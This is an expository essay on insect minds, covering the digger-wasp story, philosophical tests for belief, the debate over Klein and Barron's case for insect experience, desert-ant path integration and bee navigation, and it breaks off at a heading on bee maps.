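The digger wasp *Sphex*, which checks her burrow again each time someone moves her cricket, has been the standard example of insect rigidity for decades. Keijzer's *The Sphex story* (2013) traces the example to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and every time she dragged it back and went in alone. But when he tested another colony of the same species, a wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same.

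The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp, which stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repeats. A popular science book of 1931 reported their result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, seems to have taken the story from that book in 1963 but left out the Peckhams. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter then made his version famous, and many others, including Carruthers, repeated it.

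The largest test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each.

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all fifteen times | 12 |
| Broke the loop and pulled the prey in | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had found that some wasps of another genus go inside to turn round.

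None of this shows that the wasps have beliefs. A wasp might break the loop because her tendency to go inside weakens each time she does it. Better evidence comes from a digger wasp that looks after several nests at once. Gerard Baerends replaced the wasps' burrows with plaster ones so he could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found on one inspection affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day, and even the next. She was using information about a nest after she had left it, which no one would expect from the famous story.

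### Morgan's canon

People who doubt that insects have beliefs often appeal to a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan put forward in 1892, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can fairly explain it by a lower one. Curry gives an example from Morgan, who disputed George Romanes's claim that dogs have a general idea of things that are good to eat. Morgan replied that dogs need only recognise particular things as good to eat. By the 1930s many psychologists took the rule to forbid talk of animal minds altogether, but Curry argues that Morgan only wanted researchers to consider the alternatives properly first.

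Morgan's "higher" and "lower" refer to a scale of mental faculties modelled on the human mind, so his rule can favour the more complicated explanation. The five separate modules that Carruthers rejects for bees would be more complicated than a single shared memory. Proposing them seems more cautious mainly because they sound less human.

Even conditioning may be less simple than it looks. If learning only strengthened or weakened a link between a signal and a reward, adding unrewarded trials should slow it down. Carruthers cites evidence that animals need the same number of rewarded trials either way, which suggests that they may be estimating rates of reward. Heyes, however, warns in *Simple Minds* against "association-blindness", the failure to consider associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour. Her warning is a good reason to look for rival explanations, but to choose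 between them researchers need an experiment in which the rivals predict different behaviour.

### The proposed tests

Some philosophers would rule insects out before any experiment. Donald Davidson held that only creatures that use and interpret language can have beliefs. John McDowell requires a thinker to appreciate reasons as reasons, and John Searle ties beliefs and desires to consciousness. Carruthers answers Davidson with his point about the ape and the termites, and adds that Einstein may have had thoughts nobody else could share, which would still have been thoughts. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals*, against views like McDowell's, that animals can have reasons for acting in particular contexts without full conceptual abilities.

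The other proposals lead to tests that researchers could try on insects. Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1964 that a creature without language has beliefs only if it can learn and different kinds of evidence can affect what it believes. Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, a thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". Carruthers requires only that the creature can replace each part of a thought with some of its other concepts.

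Carruthers' reply is strong enough that an insect shouldn't be disqualified for failing the test of causal understanding. But it should have to pass the first test, because without separate information and goal states it has nothing that could be called a belief or a desire.

| Test | Who proposes it | An insect would pass if | An insect would fail if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate information and goal states | Carruthers | it used one memory of a place in different ways as its needs changed | each need simply triggered its own fixed routine |
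| Use away from the stimulus | Camp | it set off for a remembered site that it could not see or smell | it acted only when a cue from the site was present |
| Correction by evidence | Bennett | it stopped flying to a site after learning, in any of several ways, that the food had gone | only one fixed cue could ever change its behaviour |
| Recombination of parts | Evans; Carruthers in a weaker form | having stored "nectar north" and "pollen east", it could also store "pollen north" | it could store each combination only as an indivisible whole |
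| Sensitivity to changed value | Heyes and Dickinson | it stopped working for a food that had lost its value, before meeting that food again in the same setting | it carried on out of habit |
| Causal understanding | Heyes and Dickinson; Bermúdez | it stopped performing an action once the reward came just as often without it | it behaved like the pigeon and resumed the action that cost it food |

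## The case that insects have subjective experience, and its critics

A bee might pass all these tests and still have no subjective experience. The experience at issue is very basic, and a creature can have it without reflecting on itself or on what it feels.

The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein made the best-known case that insects have it in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They argued from how insect brains are organised rather than from how cleverly insects behave. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, then restated the argument in a journal that invites replies, and 19 commentaries followed. It goes like this:

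1. The vertebrate midbrain and the structures linked to it build a single model of the moving animal in its surroundings, weighted by what the animal needs.
2. Building a model of this kind is enough for subjective experience.
3. The central complex of the insect brain and the structures linked to it do the same job.
4. Insects therefore have the capacity for subjective experience.

The conclusion is that insects have the capacity for subjective experience. It leaves open what they experience, which could be very unlike what a person does. Jonathan Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), describes the reasoning as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory of consciousness. If the theory is wrong about people, we can't use the analogy to draw conclusions about insects.

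The first premise is about how every moving animal has to distinguish its own movement from movement in its surroundings. When a fish turns, for example, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and it has to tell this apart from the movement of a predator. Doing this once, in a model that all the senses share, takes less work than doing it separately for each sense. In mammals, the superior colliculus in the roof of the midbrain receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin, as well as information about balance and eye position, so it can allow for the animal's own movement.

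### Experience without a cortex

The second premise is more controversial, because many neuroscientists think human experience depends on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Klein and Barron rely here on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that the cortex supplies much of what we are conscious of, but that the mechanism that makes us conscious at all is in the upper brainstem, which includes the midbrain.

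Some of his evidence comes from the surgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper. They removed large pieces of cortex from epilepsy patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, and kept talking to them during the operations. By 1954 they had experience of 750 such operations, and removing cortex had never interrupted a patient's consciousness.

Penfield and Jasper sometimes triggered seizures by accident when they stimulated the cortex with electricity. They produced every kind except the absence seizure, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on as if nothing had happened. In cats, stimulating the thalamus, deep in the brain, could produce the electrical pattern of these seizures. Penfield and Jasper concluded that the lapse of consciousness began below the cortex.

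This shows that people can lose a lot of cortex and stay conscious, but not that they can lose all of it. Merker acknowledges that massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually leaves an adult in a vegetative state. He attributes this to the damage also disrupting brainstem areas that normally receive signals from the cortex.

Children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex, are therefore important to Merker's case. Some of them smile, laugh and cry in response to events around them, and he argues that they are conscious. But they can't tell anyone what they feel, and some cortex often survives. Someone who doubts that a bee's behaviour is evidence of experience can raise the same doubt about these children, though it is harder to accept when the behaviour is a child's laughter.

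In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), Brian Key and colleagues say that such arguments overreach and that there is strong evidence that people need their cortex for subjective experience. In *Insects* (2016), Hill objects that the behaviour a midbrain can support is too primitive to be a sign of experience.

Blindsight is a more direct challenge. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but if asked to guess, they can often point to a light there or tell which way it is moving. This ability can survive even when surgeons have removed the entire cortex on one side, leaving the superior colliculus as the only target for signals from the eye. So the structure that Klein and Barron compare to the insect's central complex can be active while the person sees nothing. Allen-Hermanson (2016) argues that blindsight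 therefore can't be evidence that the midbrain is enough for awareness.

Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, reply that these patients have lost one kind of content, visual experience, but kept the capacity for experience. They also point out that an animal with a damaged cortex differs from one that never had a cortex. They think it is worth exploring a suggestion by the commentators Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg that the mammalian cortex took over work that the midbrain does in other vertebrates.

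If that is what happened, blindsight doesn't refute their theory, but human patients don't give it much support either, because a midbrain that has lost some of its functions to other parts of the brain can't show what a midbrain can do alone. The evidence from anaesthesia has a similar problem. Klein and Barron cite a study in which people waking from anaesthesia first regained consciousness with only minimal activity in the cortex. The cortex was therefore still partly active, although they argue that losing the area involved, the anterior cingulate cortex, doesn't make people unconscious.

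### The same jobs in an insect brain

The insect brain looks nothing like a midbrain, so the third premise depends on matching the jobs that the parts do.

| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Tracking the body's needs | Hypothalamus and nearby structures | Small clusters of neurons that adjust activity elsewhere |
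| Learning what matters | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region where signals from the other parts meet |

Merker himself did not think in 2007 that insects qualified. He cited an older account, inspired by Brooks' walking robots, in which an insect's brain collects sensory information but the nerve centres along its body determine what it does. Klein and Barron consider this account outdated, because a small lesion near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start actions on its own. Merker (2016) welcomed the newer evidence in *Insects join the consciousness fray*.

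Klein and Barron don't think it matters that insects have few neurons, as long as they have enough to do the job. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, is larger than a honeybee's entire brain, but in bees, clusters of just a few neurons do a similar job.

Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, doubt that insects build an integrated model. They argue that relatively simple, separate mechanisms can explain how ants and bees navigate, and they see no evidence that these insects can relate any two objects in space. Klein and Barron had already said that by "model" they mean something the brain can put together from moment to moment, without storing anything like a map.

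This makes the third premise easier to defend and the second one harder. The circuit that turns a fly back to its course combines the fly's heading with its goal, and it could well be part of a model in this less demanding sense. But the less a model has to contain, the less obvious it is that having one is enough for experience.

### Jellyfish and worms

Klein and Barron don't think box jellyfish are conscious, even though these animals have eyes with lenses and actively hunt their prey. Each of a jellyfish's sense organs acts separately on the nerves and muscles near it, so the animal steers without bringing the information together in one place.

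The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a harder case. Its nervous system is centralised, it can learn, and it combines signals about heat, touch, chemicals and the state of its own body. But it has no senses that tell it where things are, so it can't represent its own position or that of anything else. A starving worm moves about more and disperses at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee goes back to a place where it found food before, even if there is none there now. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm only reacts to its immediate state, and that this isn't enough for experience.

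They also exclude all plants and, as far as anyone knew in 2016, all existing machines.

### Would a robot qualify?

Cruse and Schilling argue that if Klein and Barron are right, a network called reaCog should have subjective experience too. They built it to control a six-legged robot. It selects actions, navigates, learns and has an internal model of the robot's body. It can also plan ahead by trying out solutions to a problem, which they say nobody has yet found in insects. They don't conclude that reaCog has subjective experience. They think we don't yet know what kind of neural activity produces experience, so we can't tell from a list of functions whether a robot or an insect has it.

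They support this with an experiment on people. Participants learned to press a button when they saw a single square, but not when they saw two squares, one on either side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the two squares for longer. Participants said they had seen only the two squares, but they pressed the button anyway. The single square had guided a learned response without their experiencing it, so a learned response to a stimulus is poor evidence of an experience of it. The experiment doesn't show that a brain could do everything an insect's brain does with no experience at all, because the participants were conscious throughout.

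In *Subjective experience in insects*, Adamo (2016) also thinks the definition is loose enough to include some modern robots. She adds that any extra neurons experience required would be a proportionately greater burden on an insect than on a mammal, so natural selection would be less likely to favour them. This argument assumes that experience needs extra neurons, but on Klein and Barron's view, experience comes with the system that controls the animal's behaviour, which an insect needs anyway.

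In their reply, Klein and Barron don't say whether reaCog is conscious. They say the relevant functions should be closely tied to problems that living things solved as they evolved, above all moving around under their own control. They also reject the idea that we should assume insects lack experience until someone proves otherwise. Using Morgan's canon here would mean assuming that experience is a "higher" faculty, but they think it is ancient and widespread.

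That is a reasonable answer to Morgan's canon, but it doesn't address the robot. reaCog may not meet Klein and Barron's criteria as it stands, because they require a model that includes bodily needs, and Cruse and Schilling's description of the robot mentions none. An engineer could fix that by adding a battery gauge and a rule for seeking out a charger. Few people would think this made the robot conscious, and those who don't must believe that experience requires more than the functions Klein and Barron list.

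Key also proposed networks that observe the brain's own sensory processing. Klein and Barron object that this comes close to putting a second brain inside the first. They say that if Key means only circuits that summarise sensory signals or feed back on them, insects already have those.

### The evidence since then

There is still no agreed test for subjective experience in insects. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, writes that no available empirical method can determine whether insects are conscious, and that theories disagree about whether consciousness requires particular neural structures. Many researchers have responded by collecting different kinds of evidence instead of relying on a single theory. *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) explains that the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness took this approach. The declaration described consciousness in insects as a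 realistic possibility.

Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, make a similar case in a review that covers emotion, attention, sleep and the distinction between self and other. They conclude that insects are increasingly likely to have some form of subjective experience, though nobody can be certain. They don't count simple associative learning as evidence. They are more impressed by results like these:

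- Male fruit flies that have had no chance to mate seek out alcohol.
- Honeybees can't learn to tell two camouflaged shapes apart, even after long training, unless they have first learned the same shapes without camouflage. They then do it very accurately, as if they know what to look for.
- Bumblebees that have been briefly trapped by a robotic crab spider on a flower later inspect safe flowers and reject them, as if they had seen a spider there.

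The review also describes studies of play and of pessimism after a bad experience. Each result is what we might expect of an animal with feelings, but none shows that the animal feels anything. Chittka and colleagues themselves give an example of how behavior can mislead. Animals that repeatedly suffer shocks they can't escape often stop trying, even when escape becomes possible. Experimenters have produced this apparent despair in headless cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues reply that antidepressants relieve similar states in some intact insects and probably wouldn't help a headless one. That suggests the brain is involved in the intact insects, but it doesn't show that they feel miserable.

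People with blindsight can do a lot without consciously seeing anything, so Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka (2026), in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, suggest making the evidence more specific by asking which tasks become difficult without awareness and whether bees can do them. Blindsight tends to be inflexible, and people with it often can't combine what they see with what they touch. But bees can recognise an object by touch after learning it by sight, and can learn abstract relations between shapes.

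This comparison gives some reason to think bees have more than blindsight, but people with blindsight have damaged human brains, and a task that needs awareness in such a brain might not need it in a brain built differently. The comparison also relies partly on an untested prediction. Bees can recognise a given number of items even when the items' colour, shape and arrangement vary, and Tamietto and colleagues expect people with blindsight to fail at this.

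Their proposed experiments are more promising. In one, a cue appears on the side opposite where a target will appear. People and monkeys who consciously see the cue find the target faster, because they learn to look the other way. If the cue is too faint or brief to see consciously, it slows them down. The same reversal in bees would be harder to explain by general cleverness than a high score on a difficult task would be, because awareness changes the direction of the effect.

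They also suggest letting bees decline a choice when they are unsure. Barron and a colleague had already run a similar experiment in 2013, in which bees got sugar for a right choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one, but could leave without choosing. The bees left more often when the choice was hard, which improved their results. But Klein and Barron point out that a bee might leave because neither option attracts it more than the other, without representing its own uncertainty. Tamietto and colleagues want to find cases where accuracy doesn't match confidence, as in blindsight, when people guess correctly but don't believe they saw anything.

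### Does a desire have to be felt?

Klein and Barron set out to explain experience, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness and Ego?* reported that they weren't crediting insects with deep thoughts and desires. Their model of the insect brain still resembles a belief-desire architecture, since it selects actions by combining information about the surroundings with the animal's needs. The model is less demanding than what Carruthers requires, because a brain could combine this information from moment to moment without having any discrete, structured memories that it could use for several goals. An insect might therefore be conscious by Klein and Barron's standard and have no beliefs by Carruthers's.

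On Tye's theory that isn't possible, because only a creature with beliefs and desires can have experiences.

Carruthers separates the question of whether bees have beliefs from the question of whether they are conscious. When he first argued that bees have beliefs, he thought that a mental state was conscious only if the creature could think about that state, and he doubted that bees could. He has since argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. Neither view affects his case that bees have beliefs. If he is right, a bee with no conscious experience that remembered where the nectar was and went there because it needed nectar would still have a belief and a desire in the full sense.

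Blindsight gives him some support, because it shows that information can guide action without the person experiencing it. But people with blindsight are conscious in other ways, so the condition doesn't show that a creature with no experience at all could have beliefs.

John Searle thinks that a creature that could never be conscious couldn't have beliefs. He accepts that most of a person's beliefs are unconscious at any given time, but holds that a state is a belief only if it could become conscious. His reason is that beliefs and desires present things in a particular way. Someone who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, and Searle thinks that facts about neurons and behaviour alone can't determine which she wants. If he is right, then until we know whether a bee is conscious, Carruthers' tests can show only that it behaves as if it had beliefs. Someone who disagrees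 could say that how a creature uses a state is enough to determine how it represents the world. For example, a bee that can find a flower by its location but not by its scent represents the flower as being at a place.

Other philosophers connect only desire to feeling. Galen Strawson imagines creatures rooted to the ground that can't act at all, but care about the weather and are pleased when it turns out as they hoped. He thinks they have desires, because wanting something is more closely tied to being pleased by it than to trying to get it. If desire requires feeling in this way, an unfeeling bee could store information about where nectar is, but its goal would be more like a thermostat setting than a desire. If a belief must work together with a desire, the bee's stored information wouldn't be a belief either.

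On this view, Klein and Barron's conclusion would not be enough to show that insects have desires. An insect that experienced only colours and shapes would want nothing, so some of its experience would have to feel good or bad. Klein and Barron see no serious doubt that an animal feels hunger if it is conscious at all. They regard basic pain as the same kind of sensation, one that helps an animal look after its body, and think insects obviously feel it.

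## Path integration in desert ants: the simplest candidate for a representation

An animal can have beliefs only if something inside it represents the world, whether or not it feels anything. In insects, the simplest candidate for such a representation is a desert ant's running estimate of where its nest is. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on salt pans in Tunisia, where it scavenges alone for insects and other small animals killed by the heat. Its trips can cover more than a kilometre and last more than an hour, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* (2026). There are few landmarks and the nest entrance is hard to see, yet an ant that has found food runs back to the nest in a nearly straight line.

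A desert ant finds its way back to the nest by path integration, which means adding up its own movements to keep track of the direction and distance home. The result is called a home vector.

### Adding up the journey

Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, divide path integration into four parts. The animal has to estimate the direction of each stretch of its path, estimate the length of that stretch, combine the two into a vector, and add the vectors together.

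Suppose an ant walks 30 m north and then 40 m east from its nest. The nest is then 30 m to the south and 40 m to the west, so it is 50 m away on a compass bearing of about 233°. On a winding path, the ant has to do a similar sum at every step. A step of length *s* on bearing *φ* takes it *s* cos *φ* further north and *s* sin *φ* further east. The home vector is the running totals of these two distances, with their signs reversed.

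If someone now picks the ant up and puts it down 20 m further east, the nest is 67 m away on a bearing of 243°. But the ant hasn't walked those 20 m, so its home vector is still 50 m at 233°. If it follows that vector, it will end up 20 m east of the nest.

Real ants behave like this when experimenters move them. They set off in the direction that would have been right before the move, run about the right distance, and then search in widening loops, repeatedly returning to where the nest should have been. The loops are wider after a longer journey, when the ant's estimate of the nest's position is likely to be less accurate. This could mean that the ant keeps track of its uncertainty, but a simple rule linking the width of the search to the distance walked would have the same effect.

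Some species follow their home vector less completely. When experimenters move the Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* from a feeder to a nearby spot, it runs only about half the vector's length before it starts searching. In a channel, it runs the full length, so it seems to have the whole vector but to rely on it less in some surroundings.

### Stilts and stumps

The ants get their direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Researchers found it harder to work out how they measure distance. The ants judge it accurately whatever load they carry, so they don't seem to go by effort. They can also do it in complete darkness, so they don't need to see the ground moving past.

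An experiment published in 2006 tested whether desert ants use their steps to measure distance. Ants learned to walk along a 10 m channel from their nest to a feeder. The experimenters caught them at the feeder and changed the length of some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts or cutting the legs short. They then put each ant in a parallel channel with a piece of food and recorded where it stopped running home and began to search. They later retested the altered ants after the ants had walked out from the nest on their changed legs. Each group had 25 ants, and the distances are medians.

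| Legs | Distance run just after the change | Distance run when the ant had also walked out on these legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The ants on stilts ran too far, and those on stumps stopped too soon. When they made both the outward and homeward journeys on the altered legs, the error disappeared, so the operation hadn't made them bad at judging distance. They had been matching the journey home to a measure of the journey out, and that measure depended on the length of their legs.

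The results don't fit a simple count of steps perfectly. Stilts made the ants' strides about 14% longer, which should have made them overshoot by about 1.4 m, but they overshot by about 5 m. The experimenters could predict a distance of 14.25 m, close to the real one, by assuming that these ants ran at 0.48 metres per second and took the longer strides that go with that speed, but the ants had actually averaged 0.29 metres per second.

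### What the ants' mistakes reveal

Müller and Wehner (1988) had ants walk to food along L-shaped channels and found that, on the way home, they consistently turned too far towards the inside of the bend, on a course that would cross the first part of their outward path. Müller and Wehner proposed that the ants approximate vector addition with an easier calculation, based on the average direction they have walked in, weighted by distance. Vickerstaff and Cheung (2012), in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?*, explain that this formula amounts to the correct one with rough substitutes for the sine and cosine.

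Another possibility is that the ants add correctly but their memory leaks. If, in the example above, the 30 m north had faded to 27 m by the time the ant finished walking east, it would set off at 236° instead of 233° and end up 3 m north of the nest. The ants in the channels made the same kind of mistake. A leak could also explain why ants underestimate the distance they have travelled, and do so more on longer trips. Lee and Kim (2013) describe this finding in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*.

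Vickerstaff and Cheung show that a leak would produce the same mistakes however the ant stored its vector. An ant could store its position relative to the nest or the nest's position relative to its own body. It could store either as two distances at right angles or as a distance and an angle. They conclude that behaviour alone is unlikely to reveal which method an ant uses, at least without an analysis of its random errors.

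They still think some methods would work better than others. If an ant stored a distance and an angle, the angle would have to flip by 180° as the ant crossed the place where the nest should be, and searching ants cross it repeatedly. If the ant stored the nest's position relative to its body, it would have to update that position every time it turned, and one species of *Cataglyphis* can turn at 4,000° per second. Storing distances along fixed compass directions would avoid both problems.

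### A circuit that could do the sum

In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for the central complex to store distances like these. Recording from bees, they found that two kinds of neuron converge there, one signalling the bee's heading from polarised light and the other its speed from how fast the scene moves past. Using electron microscopy, they identified cells that might keep a running total of these distances, although anatomy alone can't show that they do.

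In the model, the heading signal is a pattern of activity around a ring, and each memory cell corresponds to one compass direction. As the insect moves, its speed and heading determine how much each cell's activity rises or falls. A simplified version with eight memory cells could store the journey above as follows, where each number is the distance home along that cell's direction and a negative number means home is in the opposite direction.

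| Cell's direction | After 30 m north | After another 40 m east |
|---|---|---|
| North | −30 | −30 |
| North-east | −21 | −49 |
| East | 0 | −40 |
| South-east | 21 | −7 |
| South | 30 | 30 |
| South-west | 21 | 49 |
| West | 0 | 40 |
| North-west | −21 | 7 |

Each cell only has to add up its own changes, and none of them stores "50 m" or "233°". But together the numbers form a wave around the ring. Its peak is between south-west and west, at 233°, and its height is 50. (Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so activity below a resting level would stand for the negative numbers.)

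To steer, the circuit compares this pattern with the insect's heading. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (2019), which builds on the model, describes two sets of eight steering cells. Each set receives a copy of the memory pattern, shifted one place to the left for one set and one place to the right for the other. The insect turns one way or the other depending on which copy better fits its current heading. When it is facing home, the two fit equally well and it goes straight. Its movements on the way back reverse the earlier changes, so the wave is flat by the time it reaches the nest.

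The model shows that a few dozen neurons could be enough for path integration, and it is simple enough to run on a robot. But the physiological evidence comes from bees, while the best behavioural evidence comes from ants.

### Do flying insects do it too?

Egelhaaf and Lindemann think the evidence for path integration in flying insects is weak. An ant's steps give it a fairly reliable measure of distance, but a bee estimates distance from the movement of the scene past it, which also depends on how close its surroundings are.

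Egelhaaf and Lindemann also describe experiments in which bees reached food by a detour, then danced in the hive to indicate the straight-line direction to the food but the full distance they had flown. After a flight of 30 m north and 40 m east, such a dance would indicate 70 m rather than the straight-line distance of 50 m. The bees had therefore not combined direction and distance into a single vector, at least for the dance. They may use a different estimate when they fly, because in another experiment bees looking for food did not count stretches of the route without polarised light, although their dances did.

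Bumblebees with clipped wings show path integration when they walk, so bees have the ability in some form. Egelhaaf and Lindemann suggest that flying bees rely more on what they see around them and improve their distance estimates over repeated trips. So the bee in Carruthers' example, which finds new flowers and flies straight home, may be using a familiar view rather than a running total of its movements.

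### Heading and goal in the fruit fly

In Stone and colleagues' model, the insect steers by comparing its actual heading with the one it needs. They suggest that this comparison evolved first and that path integration developed from it. Two studies published in 2024 looked at the comparison directly in walking fruit flies.

Mussells Pires and colleagues found that one group of cells signals the fly's heading and another its goal. They also tested whether a fly can remember a direction. They blew air at it from one side for 30 seconds, turned the air off, and then rotated the visual scene by 180°. The flies typically turned back towards where the wind had come from, and they could hold that direction for several minutes. When the experimenters blocked the heading cells, the flies still turned into the wind while it was blowing, but they didn't return to that direction after it stopped. A reflex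 may be enough to make a fly face the wind, but to return to that direction later, the fly has to remember it and keep track of its own heading.

Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, studied how the two signals turn the fly. One group of cells is most active when the fly is pointing to the left of its goal, and makes it turn right. A second group does the opposite. Engineers use a similar system to keep a device aimed at a target. Its weakness is that the turning signal also falls to zero when the device is pointing in exactly the wrong direction. Flies have a third group of cells that helps with this problem by making the fly turn faster. These cells are most active when the fly is facing away from its goal.

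This resembles the division between belief and desire in one important way. When the scene jumps, only the heading signal changes with it, and the fly then turns until its heading matches the goal. Desires also vary in strength, and flies' goals may too. The flies corrected vigorously for some jumps and ignored others, and Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the brain can strengthen or weaken the signals reaching the steering cells.

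However, a ship's autopilot also has one signal for its heading and another for its course. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) describes the core job of an insect steering circuit as indicating which way to turn to reduce the difference between heading and course. On Carruthers' account, the parts of a belief can combine in new ways, but the fly's two signals are just angles and have no such parts. The fly's circuit therefore separates the roles of belief and desire, but it has little that distinguishes a mind from an autopilot.

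### One vector for two journeys

In the model of path integration, the home vector records where the nest is and sets the ant's course, so a single state provides both the information and the goal. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. An ant with only a home vector wouldn't need a separate belief about the nest and a desire to go there.

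Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* that a real ant keeps the vector from its last trip in long-term memory after it returns to the nest. The ant can also use it in reverse to find the food again, even several days later.

Experiments suggest that the ant uses the same record for the journey to the food and the journey home. Each time an ant reached the food, experimenters moved it to a nearby place and let it walk home from there. Even after dozens of trips, the ants hadn't learned the direct way home from that place, but they had adjusted the direction of their home vector. On their next trips to the food, they changed their outward direction by the same amount, although nobody had moved the food. If they had stored the two directions separately, there would be no obvious reason for both to change.

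This is better evidence than Carruthers had for his claim that a bee can reverse what it knows about the position of nectar to find its way home. It also brings the ant closer to having separate information and goals, because the ant can keep a vector overnight without acting on it and then use it when foraging. The 2019 model does this with a switch. The insect's steering cells receive the home vector on both journeys, and the model adds a signal from the stored vector when the insect is going back to the food. But a switch between two destinations is a very limited kind of desire. Ants can also store vectors to several feeding sites, and whether they can use these to take shortcuts is part of the dispute about maps.

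### Does the vector represent anything?

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argued in *The Organization of Learning* (1990) that path integration involves representation in the full sense. On his view, a brain represents part of the world when something in the brain has the same structure as that part of the world and the animal uses the match. The stretches of an ant's journey add up to its position, and its brain adds up signals for those stretches in the same way. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and Adam Philip King call a stored quantity like this running total a symbol. The brain has to add each new stretch to the total and store the result in a form it can use later.

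A symbol in this sense needn't look like a written number. Gallistel's own 1990 model used square roots and angles to work out the way home, but Vickerstaff and Cheung point out that an earlier model by Horst Mittelstaedt used neither. The wave of activity in Stone and colleagues' model could also be a symbol, as long as it holds the total and later steps can change it.

The philosopher Tyler Burge sets a stricter standard in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Many states inside animals are useful because they vary reliably with something outside, but he doesn't think this is enough for representation. He looks for perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive something as the same when its effect on the senses changes. For example, a door doesn't seem to grow as we walk towards it, even though its image on the retina grows. Burge credits some insects with perception of this kind, but he thinks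 we can explain an ant's path integration without it. On his view, the ant turns signals about its steps and headings into a course, and we needn't suppose that it has a state that is accurate or inaccurate about the world.

Desert ants have one ability that looks a little like constancy. Vickerstaff and Cheung note that the ants seem to allow for slopes, so walking over a hill doesn't make them overestimate their distance from the nest. Different leg movements therefore lead to the same estimate of horizontal distance. Burge could reply that this is just one more calculation on signals from the body. He and Gallistel could then agree on everything the ant does and still disagree about whether to call it representation.

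A sceptic might ask what the word "representation" adds once we know that some cells change their activity on the way out and change back on the way home. William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state counts as a representation only if representing is part of how it does its job. The cells' activity corresponds to the nest's direction and distance, so it would be the same after very different routes to the same place. This correspondence explains why the mechanism gets ants home, and why an ant that someone has moved searches in the wrong place.

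The home vector therefore meets the ordinary requirements for a representation: it stands for the position of the nest, it can be wrong, and the ant uses it because it is usually right. It is less like a belief, because almost nothing can correct it. Voegeli and colleagues describe ants that experimenters catch at the food and put down right beside their nest entrance. Such an ant can smell the nest, see the familiar small landmarks, and meet other ants running in and out, but it still runs off in the direction its vector gives, away from the nest. The vector resets to zero only when the ant is inside the nest.

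Landmarks can affect where an ant goes, because it can combine the direction it gets from its vector with the direction it gets from familiar views. But landmarks don't seem to change the vector itself. Bennett's test requires that different kinds of evidence be able to change a belief, so the vector alone doesn't count as one.

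## Do bees have a map, or only views and vectors?

A desert ant moved to an unfamiliar spot follows its home vector and then searches where the nest should have been. A honeybee carried several hundred metres off its route also starts in the wrong direction, but then it usually turns and flies more or less straight to the hive.

Some biologists conclude that bees have a cognitive map, a memory of how places lie relative to one another that lets them take new routes between those places. Others think that remembered views and vectors are enough to explain how bees navigate, and that the bee never combines them into a map. A map would be information that could serve many goals, because the bee could use it to reach the hive, a patch of clover or any other place it knew.

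### What a displaced bee should do

In the standard experiment, researchers catch a bee that is about to fly home from a feeder and carry it in the dark to another part of the area it knows. If the bee sees no prominent landmark there, both sides expect it to start on the course it would have flown from the feeder. They disagree about what the bee does when that course doesn't lead it to the hive.

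| What the bee has stored | What it does next | If its sun compass is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a running total of its own movements | It searches around the place where the hive should have been | It is still lost |
| Landmarks, each with the direction and distance home | It recognises a landmark and flies the vector stored with it, or the average of several | It flies the wrong way again |
| Views | It turns until what it sees best matches a remembered view, then flies that way | It gets home |
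| A map | It works out where it is, then the course to the hive or to any other place on the map | It gets home if it steers by the terrain |

### From Gould's bees to radar

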